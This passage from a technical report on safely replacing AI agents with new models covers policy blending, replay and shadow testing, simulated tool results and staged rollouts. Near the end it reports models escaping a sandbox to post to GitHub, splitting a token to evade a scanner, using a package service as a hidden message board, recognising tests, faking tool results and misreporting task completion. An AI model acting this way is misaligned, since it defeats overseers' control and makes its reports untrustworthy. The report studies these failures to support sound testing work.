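min(1, 1 − α + α · q(v)/p(v))

When the method first rejects a token in the draft, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the candidate gives a higher probability (q) than the predecessor does (p), in proportion to q − p. It then discards the rest of the draft and starts a new one after the replacement.

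The shopping agents show that this gives the right probabilities. The old agent asks for confirmation before 90% of purchases, and the new one before 50%. If the choice is a single token and α = 0.1, the program always accepts a draft of "don't ask". It accepts "ask" with probability 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.956 and otherwise replaces it with "don't ask". The blend therefore asks before 0.9 × 0.956 ≈ 86% of purchases, which is exactly the mixture's rate.

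The chance of rejecting a drafted token is α times the total variation distance between the models, or 4% here. Changing α affects how often a replacement occurs but not which tokens can replace the draft. The program can record every replacement to give a developer a list of where the candidate changed the output.

Shi and colleagues developed the method for training a small model on text it writes together with a larger one, not for updating agents. They prove that the sampling matches the mixture at every token, but not that the mixture behaves well.

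### Setting α case by case

A fixed α gives the candidate the same influence over harmless and dangerous decisions. Robotics researchers often vary it with the danger. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a learning policy shares control with a certified safe controller, and the robot executes a weighted average of their commands. Rewritten for the learning policy's share, their formula is

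α = (1 − e^(−pΔ)) / (1 − e^(−p))

Δ is the safety margin, which runs from 1 in a clearly safe state to 0 at the boundary of the safe region. The system learns the sharpness p, which sets how long the learning policy keeps most of the control as Δ falls. With p = 1, the learning policy's weight α is 0.62 at Δ = 0.5 and 0.15 at Δ = 0.1. With p = 5, α is 0.92 and 0.40 at the same two margins.

The AutoSafe system had no safety violations in four simulated tasks, each run with five random seeds. In the quadrotor task it scored 741, and the next best method scored 132. A method that switched abruptly to the safe controller scored 18 there and averaged 50 violations, though it did slightly better than AutoSafe at regulating glucose. Varying the mixing weight α isn't enough to make a system safe, since another method that adapted it only for task performance averaged more than 47,000 violations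 with the quadrotor.

AutoSafe's safety guarantee comes from the certified controller, which takes over completely when the margin reaches zero. The guarantee depends on a good model of the machine's dynamics and a reliable measure of the margin. Averaging also requires every point between two valid commands to be valid, which is true of motor forces but not of tool calls. A language-model agent can't carry out 15% of a deletion, so α has to be the probability of taking the candidate's action. If the candidate chose a dangerous action at α = 0.15, the agent would carry it out in full 15% of the time.

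Amazon's Alexa team varied α by type of request. In *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022), a policy decides which skill, such as weather or shopping, should handle each request. Retraining the policy to please users could make it worse at handling uncommon kinds of request, even if average satisfaction rose. So the team trained one model to copy the current policy and another to increase satisfaction, and the system chose between them at random for each request.

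For each intent (a type of request), they measured the expected agreement k between the new model and the current policy, which is 1 minus their average total variation distance. They also set a minimum agreement k_min. If k is below k_min, the new model's share is

α = (1 − k_min) / (1 − k)

and otherwise it handles everything. For example, if the models agree on 80% of requests for an intent and the minimum is 90%, the new model gets half of them. It would change 20% of the decisions it makes, so 10% of all decisions for that intent change.

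Kachuee and colleagues tested four weekly updates with about 6 million customers and a minimum of 90%. User satisfaction, as measured by their reward, generally improved, though the fourth model did slightly worse than the third. The updated systems matched the earlier policy on about 98% of decisions overall. The limit depends on how accurately the copy reproduces the current policy, and it counts all changed decisions equally, however serious they are. Because it applies to an average over each intent, all the changes could fall on one small group of similar requests.

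### Using the old model's record to set a limit

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the expected harm instead of the amount of change. Their blend gives an action a probability proportional to

min( p_new(a), c · p_old(a) )

The cap c limits how many times more likely an action can be under the blend than under the predecessor, apart from a small adjustment to make the probabilities add up to 1. If the predecessor deletes a database in 0.01% of cases and the candidate does so in 1%, a blend with a cap of 5 deletes it in at most about 0.05%. The blend matches the candidate's policy when the cap is very high and the predecessor's when it is low enough.

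To choose the cap c, the developer scores the harm of actions the predecessor has already taken, then estimates the blend's average harm by giving more weight to actions the blend would take more often. The estimate also includes an imaginary case with the worst possible harm and the greatest possible weight. The developer starts with a small cap and raises it until the estimate would exceed the tolerance τ, because simply picking the largest cap with an acceptable estimate would favour estimates that happened to be too low.

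If harm ranges from 0 to B, the guarantee is

average harm ≤ τ + max(τ, B − τ) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would shift, in relative terms, if one recorded case were different. The predecessor's own average harm must be within τ, new requests must resemble the recorded ones, and each model must give at least some probability to every action the other can take. The theorem also uses exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate in practice.

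For harm between 0 and 1, the imaginary case adds roughly c/(n + c) to an estimate from n records, where c is the cap. With a cap of 100 and 10,000 records, it adds about 1%, so the method couldn't certify a failure rate below about 1% even if the records contained no failures. Certifying a rate of 0.1% with the same cap would take about 100,000 records.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of biomolecular design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the constraints. The method controlled this rate, and with tolerances above 60% the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A developer trying to prevent database deletions would need a far lower tolerance.

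The method is harder to apply to agents. It can sample from the blend by proposing an action and sometimes rejecting it, but the rejection must come before the action takes effect. If the developer applies the method to each tool call separately, earlier calls change the situations in which later ones are made, and those situations may no longer resemble the predecessor's record. The guarantee is also an average over requests, so it does not ensure that any particular action is safe.

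### Giving no answer when the models disagree

A cap calibrated on the predecessor's record requires the developer to define and score harm. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid this by returning only outputs that several models could have produced. With two models, the algorithm picks one at random, draws an output y from it and accepts y with probability

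min(p_old(y), p_new(y)) / ( ½ · (p_old(y) + p_new(y)) )

It makes up to R attempts and gives no answer if all of them fail. For any set of outputs that someone might consider unsafe,

chance of an unsafe output ≤ R · (the safer model's chance)

This holds even if the developer doesn't know which model is safer or which outputs are unsafe. But if both models are unsafe on a request, the blend may be too.

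With two models, the chance of no answer after R attempts is TV^R, where TV is the total variation distance between the models. The shopping agents have a distance of 0.4, so this chance is 40% with one attempt and 6.4% with three. A badly behaved candidate can't push the risk above the bound, but it can stop the system from answering at all. If the developer sends unanswered requests to the predecessor, the risk is at most R + 1 times the predecessor's, but the system no longer protects users from the predecessor's faults.

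Long outputs make agreement rare. In an earlier example, one model began 50% of its replies with "Sure" and the other 75%. If a reply contains 100 such independent choices of wording, the overlap between the models (1 − TV) is at most about 3%. Ten attempts would then all fail at least 73% of the time, even if the models agreed on everything that matters. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, tightly specified outputs, so the method suits a choice among a few tool calls better than a long report. Their bound covers one request at a time, so the risk can add up over a run with many actions.

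They tested the idea on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which secretly encoded a card number in every image. Picking a source at random would release such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, though with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. With one attempt, it returned no image for 37% of prompts, but with four attempts it returned an image for every prompt. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that sometimes returns a rejected output, instead of nothing, when all attempts fail.

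### The midpoint between two safe choices

Suppose the predecessor steers left around an obstacle and the candidate steers right. Averaging their steering commands drives the vehicle into it.

This problem also arises in shared control, where a person and a computer operate a machine together. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) describe many such systems as blending the operator's command with the robot's prediction of what the operator wants. They propose that the weight given to the prediction should depend on confidence in it. A user study in their *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) suggests that this weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user.

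Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Giving the operator and the computer near-equal weight can cause a collision, while a very unequal split avoids it by letting one override the other. He proves that averaging is optimal when each side's likely paths cluster around a single route, but not in general when either side has several distinct routes. His alternative searches several safe routes for one that fits both sides. For example, if the operator is going left and the computer's highest-ranked route goes right, the computer can still go left if it also has a safe route there. He ran no experiments.

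Language models choose between "left" and "right" instead of averaging them, but a geometric mixture can still make the collision more likely. Suppose the predecessor chooses left 98.9% of the time, straight ahead 1% and right 0.1%, and the candidate has the same figures with left and right swapped. With equal shares, their geometric mixture goes straight ahead about 14% of the time, up from 1% in either model, because each model gives the other's preferred direction an even lower probability than straight ahead.

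An arithmetic mixture has only a 1% chance of going straight ahead at any one step, but repeated choices can cause the same collision. Suppose the obstacle is ten steps away, each step moves the vehicle one unit left or right, and the vehicle must end up at least four units to one side to miss the obstacle. If one model always steers left and the other always steers right, either alone would avoid it. But if a coin flip picks which model steers at each step, the vehicle hits the obstacle about 66% of the time.

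One remedy is to avoid sharing control where the routes divide. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained a robot arm to give the operator more control at such points, for example when it could reach for either of two objects. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* combines the person's and the robot's input to choose a wheelchair's next local goal, instead of averaging their motor commands. The equivalent for a language-model agent is to choose a plan and let one model carry it out.

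### Plans that don't fit together

An agent's plan can fail in the same way. Suppose two agents have to edit a file:

| Model | Step one | Step two |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | Copies the original to a backup | Overwrites the original |
| Candidate | Writes the new version to a separate file | Checks the separate file |

Either plan keeps a copy of the original. If the candidate takes step one and the predecessor takes step two, the agent overwrites the original without a backup. With α = 5% per step, this happens in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of runs, although neither model alone ever loses the original. (The opposite order leaves a backup and then looks for a separate file that doesn't exist, which wastes time but loses nothing.)

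Runs that contain steps from both models become common as tasks get longer. With ten steps and α = 5%, the predecessor takes every step in 0.95^10 ≈ 60% of runs and the candidate takes every step in practically none, so about 40% of runs are mixed. Tests of either model alone include no mixed runs. With 50 steps, 92% of runs are mixed. To keep the share below 5% in a ten-step task, α would have to be about 0.5%.

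The calculations above assume that each model's behavior is fixed, which is too pessimistic for a capable model, because each model reads the transcript and can adapt. The predecessor might notice that there is no backup and make one before overwriting the file. Similarly, a driver who finds the car already on the left of the obstacle will usually continue left.

But adapting depends on what the transcript contains. A transcript usually doesn't list steps nobody took, so the predecessor has to notice that a backup is missing. The candidate may also have relied on an assumption it never wrote down, such as that the original would stay untouched until the check was finished. If the program removes a model's private reasoning between steps, even assumptions the model wrote down can disappear.

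*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested handovers in conversations that required answering questions or following instructions over several turns. Handing only the last turn to another model produced statistically significant changes compared with using that model throughout. Some handovers improved the results and others worsened them. The study attributes these effects partly to habits the first model established earlier in the conversation, such as formatting and keeping track of constraints, not just to missing information. It did not test tool calls, where a mistake may be harder to undo.

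Developers can test for bad combinations directly by letting the candidate take one step and the predecessor finish the task. Conservative policy iteration uses the same comparison to define its expected gain. Repeating the test at every step of a ten-step task takes ten times as many runs, and still doesn't cover runs that switch between the models several times.

### Swapping models in the middle of a task

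Even after a single switch, the new model normally has to reread the whole transcript. A transformer (the usual kind of language model) stores intermediate results as it reads so that it doesn't have to process the same text again, but these results depend on its weights, so another model normally can't use them. Mixing the models by action therefore takes more computation than you would expect from the small α, because each model has to read the other's steps before it can take its own.

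Recurrent models compress all their input into a state of fixed size, which may not contain what the new model needs. Qureshi (2026) gives a simple case in *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration*. Suppose a model reads two numbers and stores λ times the first plus the second. With λ = 0.5, the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 0) both leave a state of 2. A new model with λ = 0.8 would have stored 2.6 for (2, 1) and 3.2 for (4, 0), and the old state is not enough to determine which is correct.

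Keeping the inputs or storing some extra information before the update solves the problem. For certain linear models with a state of d numbers, Qureshi proves that storing kd more numbers is enough to recover the new state with an error that shrinks as the (k + 1)th power of the size of the update. The result does not extend to arbitrary changes in a network with many layers. In a test on small language models, using the old state after an update barely changed the predictions, but the models' design made the state less important.

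Written memory lasts longer than a model's internal state, and its format affects how well it survives a switch. Goyal and Ray, whose experiment on swapping memory writers came up earlier, compare four formats:

| Format | What the new model receives | Risk in an update |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript | All the original text | Each reading has to process the full history |
| Searchable pieces of the transcript | Original text that matches a query | A new search model needs a new index, and a poor search misses evidence |
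| Notes | The old model's summary | The old model may have left out what the new one needs |
| Facts in fixed fields | Values for fields set in advance | Facts without a field are lost |

When one model replaces another mid-task, the transcript is the safest format for passing on context, provided the new model can read all of it. Fixed fields are useful for facts every model must have, such as whether a backup exists and which actions the user has approved. The developer can also use them to record assumptions that a transcript might leave unstated.

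Shared memory can also spread a mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one bad entry can affect an agent for many later steps. If the candidate writes a false note in one conversation and the predecessor reads it in the next, the candidate can influence the predecessor even when each conversation uses only one model.

### When to mix whole tasks

Mixing whole tasks makes a blend's failures predictable from tests of the two models. If their failure rates are f_old and f_new and a random draw assigns each task to one of them, the overall rate is

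(1 − α) · f_old + α · f_new

If the predecessor deletes a database in 0.01% of runs and the candidate in 1%, giving the candidate 5% of tasks produces a rate of about 0.06%. The combined rate can't exceed that of the worse model, which isn't guaranteed in general when the models are blended at individual steps. The two models must not affect each other through shared files or memory, so each unit of work assigned to a model has to include everything that shares them. If an agent remembers a user between conversations, the unit may be the user, with each user assigned to one model.

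Mixing smaller units makes sense when each decision is independent of the others, as in Alexa's choice of a skill for a request. It can also work for text that a person or program checks before it is used, since a bad combination then only requires another attempt. When later steps depend on earlier ones, the model that starts a task should normally finish it, especially if a step can delete data, send money or contact someone. If the developer has to withdraw the candidate during such a task, the safest time to switch is after the candidate has completed or undone its current change and recorded the result.

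## Testing the new model on the old model's traffic

A developer can see how the new model handles real user requests before any user depends on it. Live shadow deployment sends the new model copies of requests as they arrive, while replay uses stored conversations from the old model's deployment.

### Copying live requests

Cloud platforms offer shadow deployment as a standard feature. In Together AI's *Shadow experiments*, the predecessor answers every request while the platform copies a share of them, such as 10%, to the candidate. The platform measures how the candidate handles them and discards its answers. The developer can sample requests at random or copy every request from a fixed share of users. AWS's *Shadow tests* lets the developer discard the candidate's answers or log them for later comparison.

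Both services mainly compare speed and error rates under real load. To learn whether the candidate's answers are good, the developer has to log and grade them, which creates a second store of whatever personal details the users typed. The developer also has to check that the copied requests arrived, because Together AI's platform drops them without alerting the application if the candidate's server is down. The developer might then find no bad answers only because the candidate received no requests.

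A shadow agent's tools need to be disconnected or simulated, because they can have real effects even if its answers are discarded. For example, if the candidate receives a copied request to buy a kettle and its tools are connected, it will order a second one. The test also can't show how a whole conversation with the candidate would have gone, because the user is replying to the old model.

### Replaying stored conversations

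The most thorough public test of replay comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from the predecessor's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
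3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model, one set for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the measured rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade the candidate's real traffic in the same way and publish how far off the forecasts were.

They applied this to four successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

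The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A program removed account IDs and other identifying information before the tests, and the paper gives only aggregate results. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats and business, API and coding-agent traffic. They also left out conversations with attached files because their software couldn't process the files. The main forecasts therefore don't cover misbehavior that occurs only when a candidate model opens an attachment.

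### How good the forecasts were

Across the three launches after GPT-5, 13 of the harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, predicted seven (54%). Three of its six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change. Replay's one miss was on the rate of sexual content from GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose by two thirds.

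Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some forecasts were much further off. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
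| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a change in the wrong direction.

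Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses. The results did not support the first, that replay would predict better than assuming every rate stays the same. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depends heavily on common behaviours. Replay's success on tool results almost offset its failure on untrue statements, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

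Replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. Nobody knows before release which group a behaviour will fall into. Still, replay can predict an increase, which the no-change assumption never can, and it did predict that invented tool results would triple.

The second hypothesis was that replay would estimate rates more accurately than the challenging prompts. It did so in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but this is weaker support than the p-value suggests. The forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release gave p = 0.13. Williams and colleagues then improved the simulation before looking at the outcomes, and corrected errors in the comparison figures after looking, so they don't count the final result as confirmation.

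The third was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. The audit of real traffic found none. At a rate of 0.003%, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and hardly ever fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes the audit catches anything that appears ten times or more. The evidence for that is thin, since the models introduced only one new misbehaviour in this period, calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1. An audit of replayed conversations run afterwards did find it.

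### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because users' conversations change after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. Any difference between the simulated and real rates on those conversations comes from the environment. The difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's comes from the change in conversations.

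The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast looks perfect despite both errors.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users. Before a release, a developer can check for this kind of error by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known real rates.

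Using the most recent conversations should reduce the other error. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to system prompts.

### Situations the old model never created

Replay has a more basic weakness for agents. It compares the two models only on the distribution of situations the old model encounters, so it misses situations that only the new model would create.

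Suppose the new model skips asking its user to confirm a purchase at step two, then reaches the payment page at step five. If we replay the old model's transcript, stop just before step two and have the new model choose one action, we see only that it skips the question. If we stop just before step five instead, the new model starts from a transcript in which the user has already confirmed the purchase. Neither test shows what the new model does on the payment page without a confirmation.

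This may matter little for ordinary chat. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. It matters more for long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access to it.

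In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off outside systems, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead, so their transcripts couldn't have been used to start a test 50 minutes into such an attempt. In another case, the model split an access token in two to get past a scanner. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

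Testers can find failures like these only if the candidate continues from the stored starting point by itself and something answers its tool calls.

### Answering the candidate's tool calls

If the candidate uses real tools during the test, it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Simulated tool results could lead it to take actions it would never take in practice, or make a dangerous action look harmless.

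Replaying recorded tool results avoids both problems as long as the new model makes the same calls as the old one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "mock" replay that gives a new model the old run's tool results, then compares the two models' inferences and final verdicts in a report. If the new model opens a different file, though, the record has no result for it. The paper also proposes a "live" replay that carries out the old plan on current systems, but the state of those systems will have changed since the original run.

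*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) combines the two. Its software records each model call, tool call and routing decision in a run, removing secrets before it stores anything. The developer then chooses which steps to replay from the record and which to run again. In one of the paper's six test incidents, an agent sold about $190,000 of shares when the request was for about $1,000. The developer can check whether a repaired trading tool blocks the sale by replaying the model's order from the record and running the tool live. Replaying every step would not test the repair, because the repaired tool would never run.

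*Chronicle* stops with an error if the new run makes more or fewer calls to a recorded step than the old one did. It doesn't detect changes in the order of steps, so an agent that overwrites a file before backing it up could be mistaken for one that makes the backup first. Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools in a sandbox. They built the software to test changes to an agent's code, and their test agents used scripted stand-ins for the model, so the results don't show how soon a real candidate model would diverge from the recorded run.

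Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tool results, and they gave it four aids. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4 as the predecessor and GPT-5.5 as the candidate.

| Aid | What it makes possible | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | The same call gets the same result, including temporary faults | Helps less when the candidate takes a different path |
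| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container | The simulator can run many commands and return real output | Doesn't cover commands that need a network or outside systems |
| A database of past calls and results | Shows what a tool's answers usually look like | A typical answer may be wrong in this case |
| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can look up what a call would have returned | Can't show the effect of changing anything |

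A judging model then saw a real run and a simulated one from the same starting point and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

That result shows that one judge found the simulations plausible, but they could still be inaccurate. If the simulator reports a believable success for a command that would have failed, the run can look realistic while diverging from what would have happened. A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error.

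Users also react to what an agent does. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated both the customers and the tool results for a support agent at the digital bank Nubank, so that each whole conversation depended on the candidate's choices. Across four versions the bank had already deployed, simulated failure scores correlated strongly with real ones, though four is a small sample. The team then compared new models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live test, the model they chose raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points. The simulation didn't use the bank's real systems, so it couldn't reveal faults in them.

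By September 2026 OpenAI was using tool simulation to assess new releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 stored coding tasks. A monitoring model looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. Flags fell overall, but those for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

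Running both models through the same simulator is sound, and better than comparing against Sol's recorded behaviour, because a fault in the simulator may affect both models about equally.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use. OpenAI has reported that this has already affected some alignment evaluations. Stored conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

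| Sign of recognition | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classified the run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| The model's reasoning discussed how people would grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

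Replay looked like real use on all three measures. Ordinary tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that the model misclassified as tests came from people trying out its abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

The result may not carry over to newer models working as agents. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI says the last figure is hard to compare because the original traffic came from several models. It puts more weight on the judge's test, in which the judge took simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. But Astra could have noticed signs of a test that the judge missed when comparing two runs.

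OpenAI also left out every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is reassuring only if a model that suspects a test writes that down. The same system card reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol, so the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that Astra didn't suspect a test.

### Using public conversations

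Outside researchers can't see a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. The team had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hiding the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

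Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. The error was less than a factor of about 11 for 95% of the forecasts. When tested on WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed its calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task was complete, than for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A small company without much traffic could use WildChat to screen a chat model, but it would learn little about an agent.

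### Failures too rare to appear

Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3. So if n samples show no failures,

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

One million conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. If the true rate is one in ten million, a test of that size would miss the problem about 90% of the time. The developer would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

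The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The sample also has to resemble future use, so no number of old conversations can rule out a failure that depends on a tool the old model didn't have.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. If a failure occurs in one in ten million conversations, and always within an identifiable 0.1% of them, its rate in that group is one in 10,000. Testing 30,000 conversations from the group would then give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The developer would have to search 30 million stored conversations to find that many, but a classifier that needs little compute could do the searching. OpenAI has a tool of this kind, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth testing.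 The test will miss any failures outside the group the classifier picks out, so prompts that people write to provoke a specific disaster remain necessary.

### What should count as passing

The developer should set the criterion before seeing any results. Alcobaça and colleagues do this for each round of testing, and keep the simulator's settings the same for the old agent and every candidate. A candidate that meets the criterion becomes eligible for a live test with some customers, and one that doesn't goes back for revision.

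For serious failures, the upper bound on the failure rate has to be within the limit, not just the observed rate. Astra had 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks, a rate of 0.063% with a 95% upper bound of about 0.083%. That would pass a limit of 0.1% but not one of 0.07%, even though the observed rate is below both.

This bound allows for chance but not for a faulty simulation. Most of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. To allow for a fivefold error, the upper bound should be no more than a fifth of the limit. If the limit is one deleted database in 10,000 runs, the candidate would need 150,000 runs without a deletion instead of 30,000.

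The developer should treat some tests as inconclusive. The simulation's forecasts for the candidate mean little if it can't reproduce the predecessor's known failure rates, or if the candidate mentions being tested far more often than models do in real use. The developer should also count the runs in which the candidate left the recorded path and depended on invented tool results, and repeat the riskiest ones in a sandbox with working copies of the tools.

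## Moving users to the new model in stages

Offline tests can't show how users will respond to the candidate over days of real use. In a staged release, the developer keeps both versions running and moves users across in steps:

1. Write down the conditions for continuing and for going back.
2. Give the candidate to a small share of users, such as 1%, while the predecessor serves the rest.
3. Wait until there is enough evidence to check the conditions.
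4. Increase the share if they hold. Otherwise return everyone to the predecessor, which is called a rollback.
5. Repeat until the candidate serves everyone.

### Canary, linear and all-at-once releases

Cloud platforms automate most of this. AWS's *Blue/Green Deployments* describes a service that starts a second set of servers with the new model, moves traffic to it and shuts down the old set at the end. After each move, the service waits for a time called the baking period. If any alarm the developer has set goes off during this period, the service returns all traffic to the old servers.

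| Mode | How traffic moves | Share exposed if an alarm goes off in the first wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | In one step | 100% | The shortest update, with one set of servers to pay for if there is no waiting time |
| Canary | A small part first, then the rest | The canary, at most 50% | Two sets of servers for the whole update |
| Linear | In n equal steps | 1/n | Two sets of servers, for a time that grows with n |

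AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* also describes rolling deployments, which add new servers in batches instead of starting a full second set.

These services continue unless an alarm goes off, so a candidate passes even if the test is too short to detect anything. The example settings in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* are a 30% canary and a wait of ten minutes. If a product has a million conversations a day, the canary would handle about 2,100 of them in that time. If the candidate raises the rate of some failure from 0.10% to 0.15%, the developer would expect about three failures instead of two. Ten minutes is enough to find out whether the new servers crash, which is mainly what the AWS service is for.

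### Assigning users, not requests

The developer should normally assign each user to one model for the whole stage. Developers commonly use a fixed scrambling rule to turn each user's ID into a number from 0 to 9,999, then give the candidate to everyone below 100. Raising the threshold to 500 adds new users without moving the first ones back. Using a different rule for each release spreads the risk of going first across users.

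If a program instead picked a model at random for each request and sent 1% of requests to the candidate, a user who made 20 requests would have an 18% chance of getting the candidate at least once. Conversations would also switch models partway through, which can cause failures that neither model has alone. If a user stopped using the service a week later, the developer couldn't tell which model was responsible.

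Assigning each user to one model isn't enough if users share resources such as code. Suppose two colleagues' agents work on the same code, one running the predecessor and the other the candidate. The candidate leaves a setting wrong, and the predecessor's next task fails because of it. Now suppose a test puts half the users on each model, and the candidate's mistakes cause extra failures equal to 0.05% of its own tasks, but half of those failures happen in the predecessor's tasks. If the usual failure rate is 0.10%, both groups will have a rate of 0.125%. The comparison will show no difference between the models, although failures have risen by a quarter.

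The shared channel may be one that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used an internal software package service as a message board by writing files to it, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

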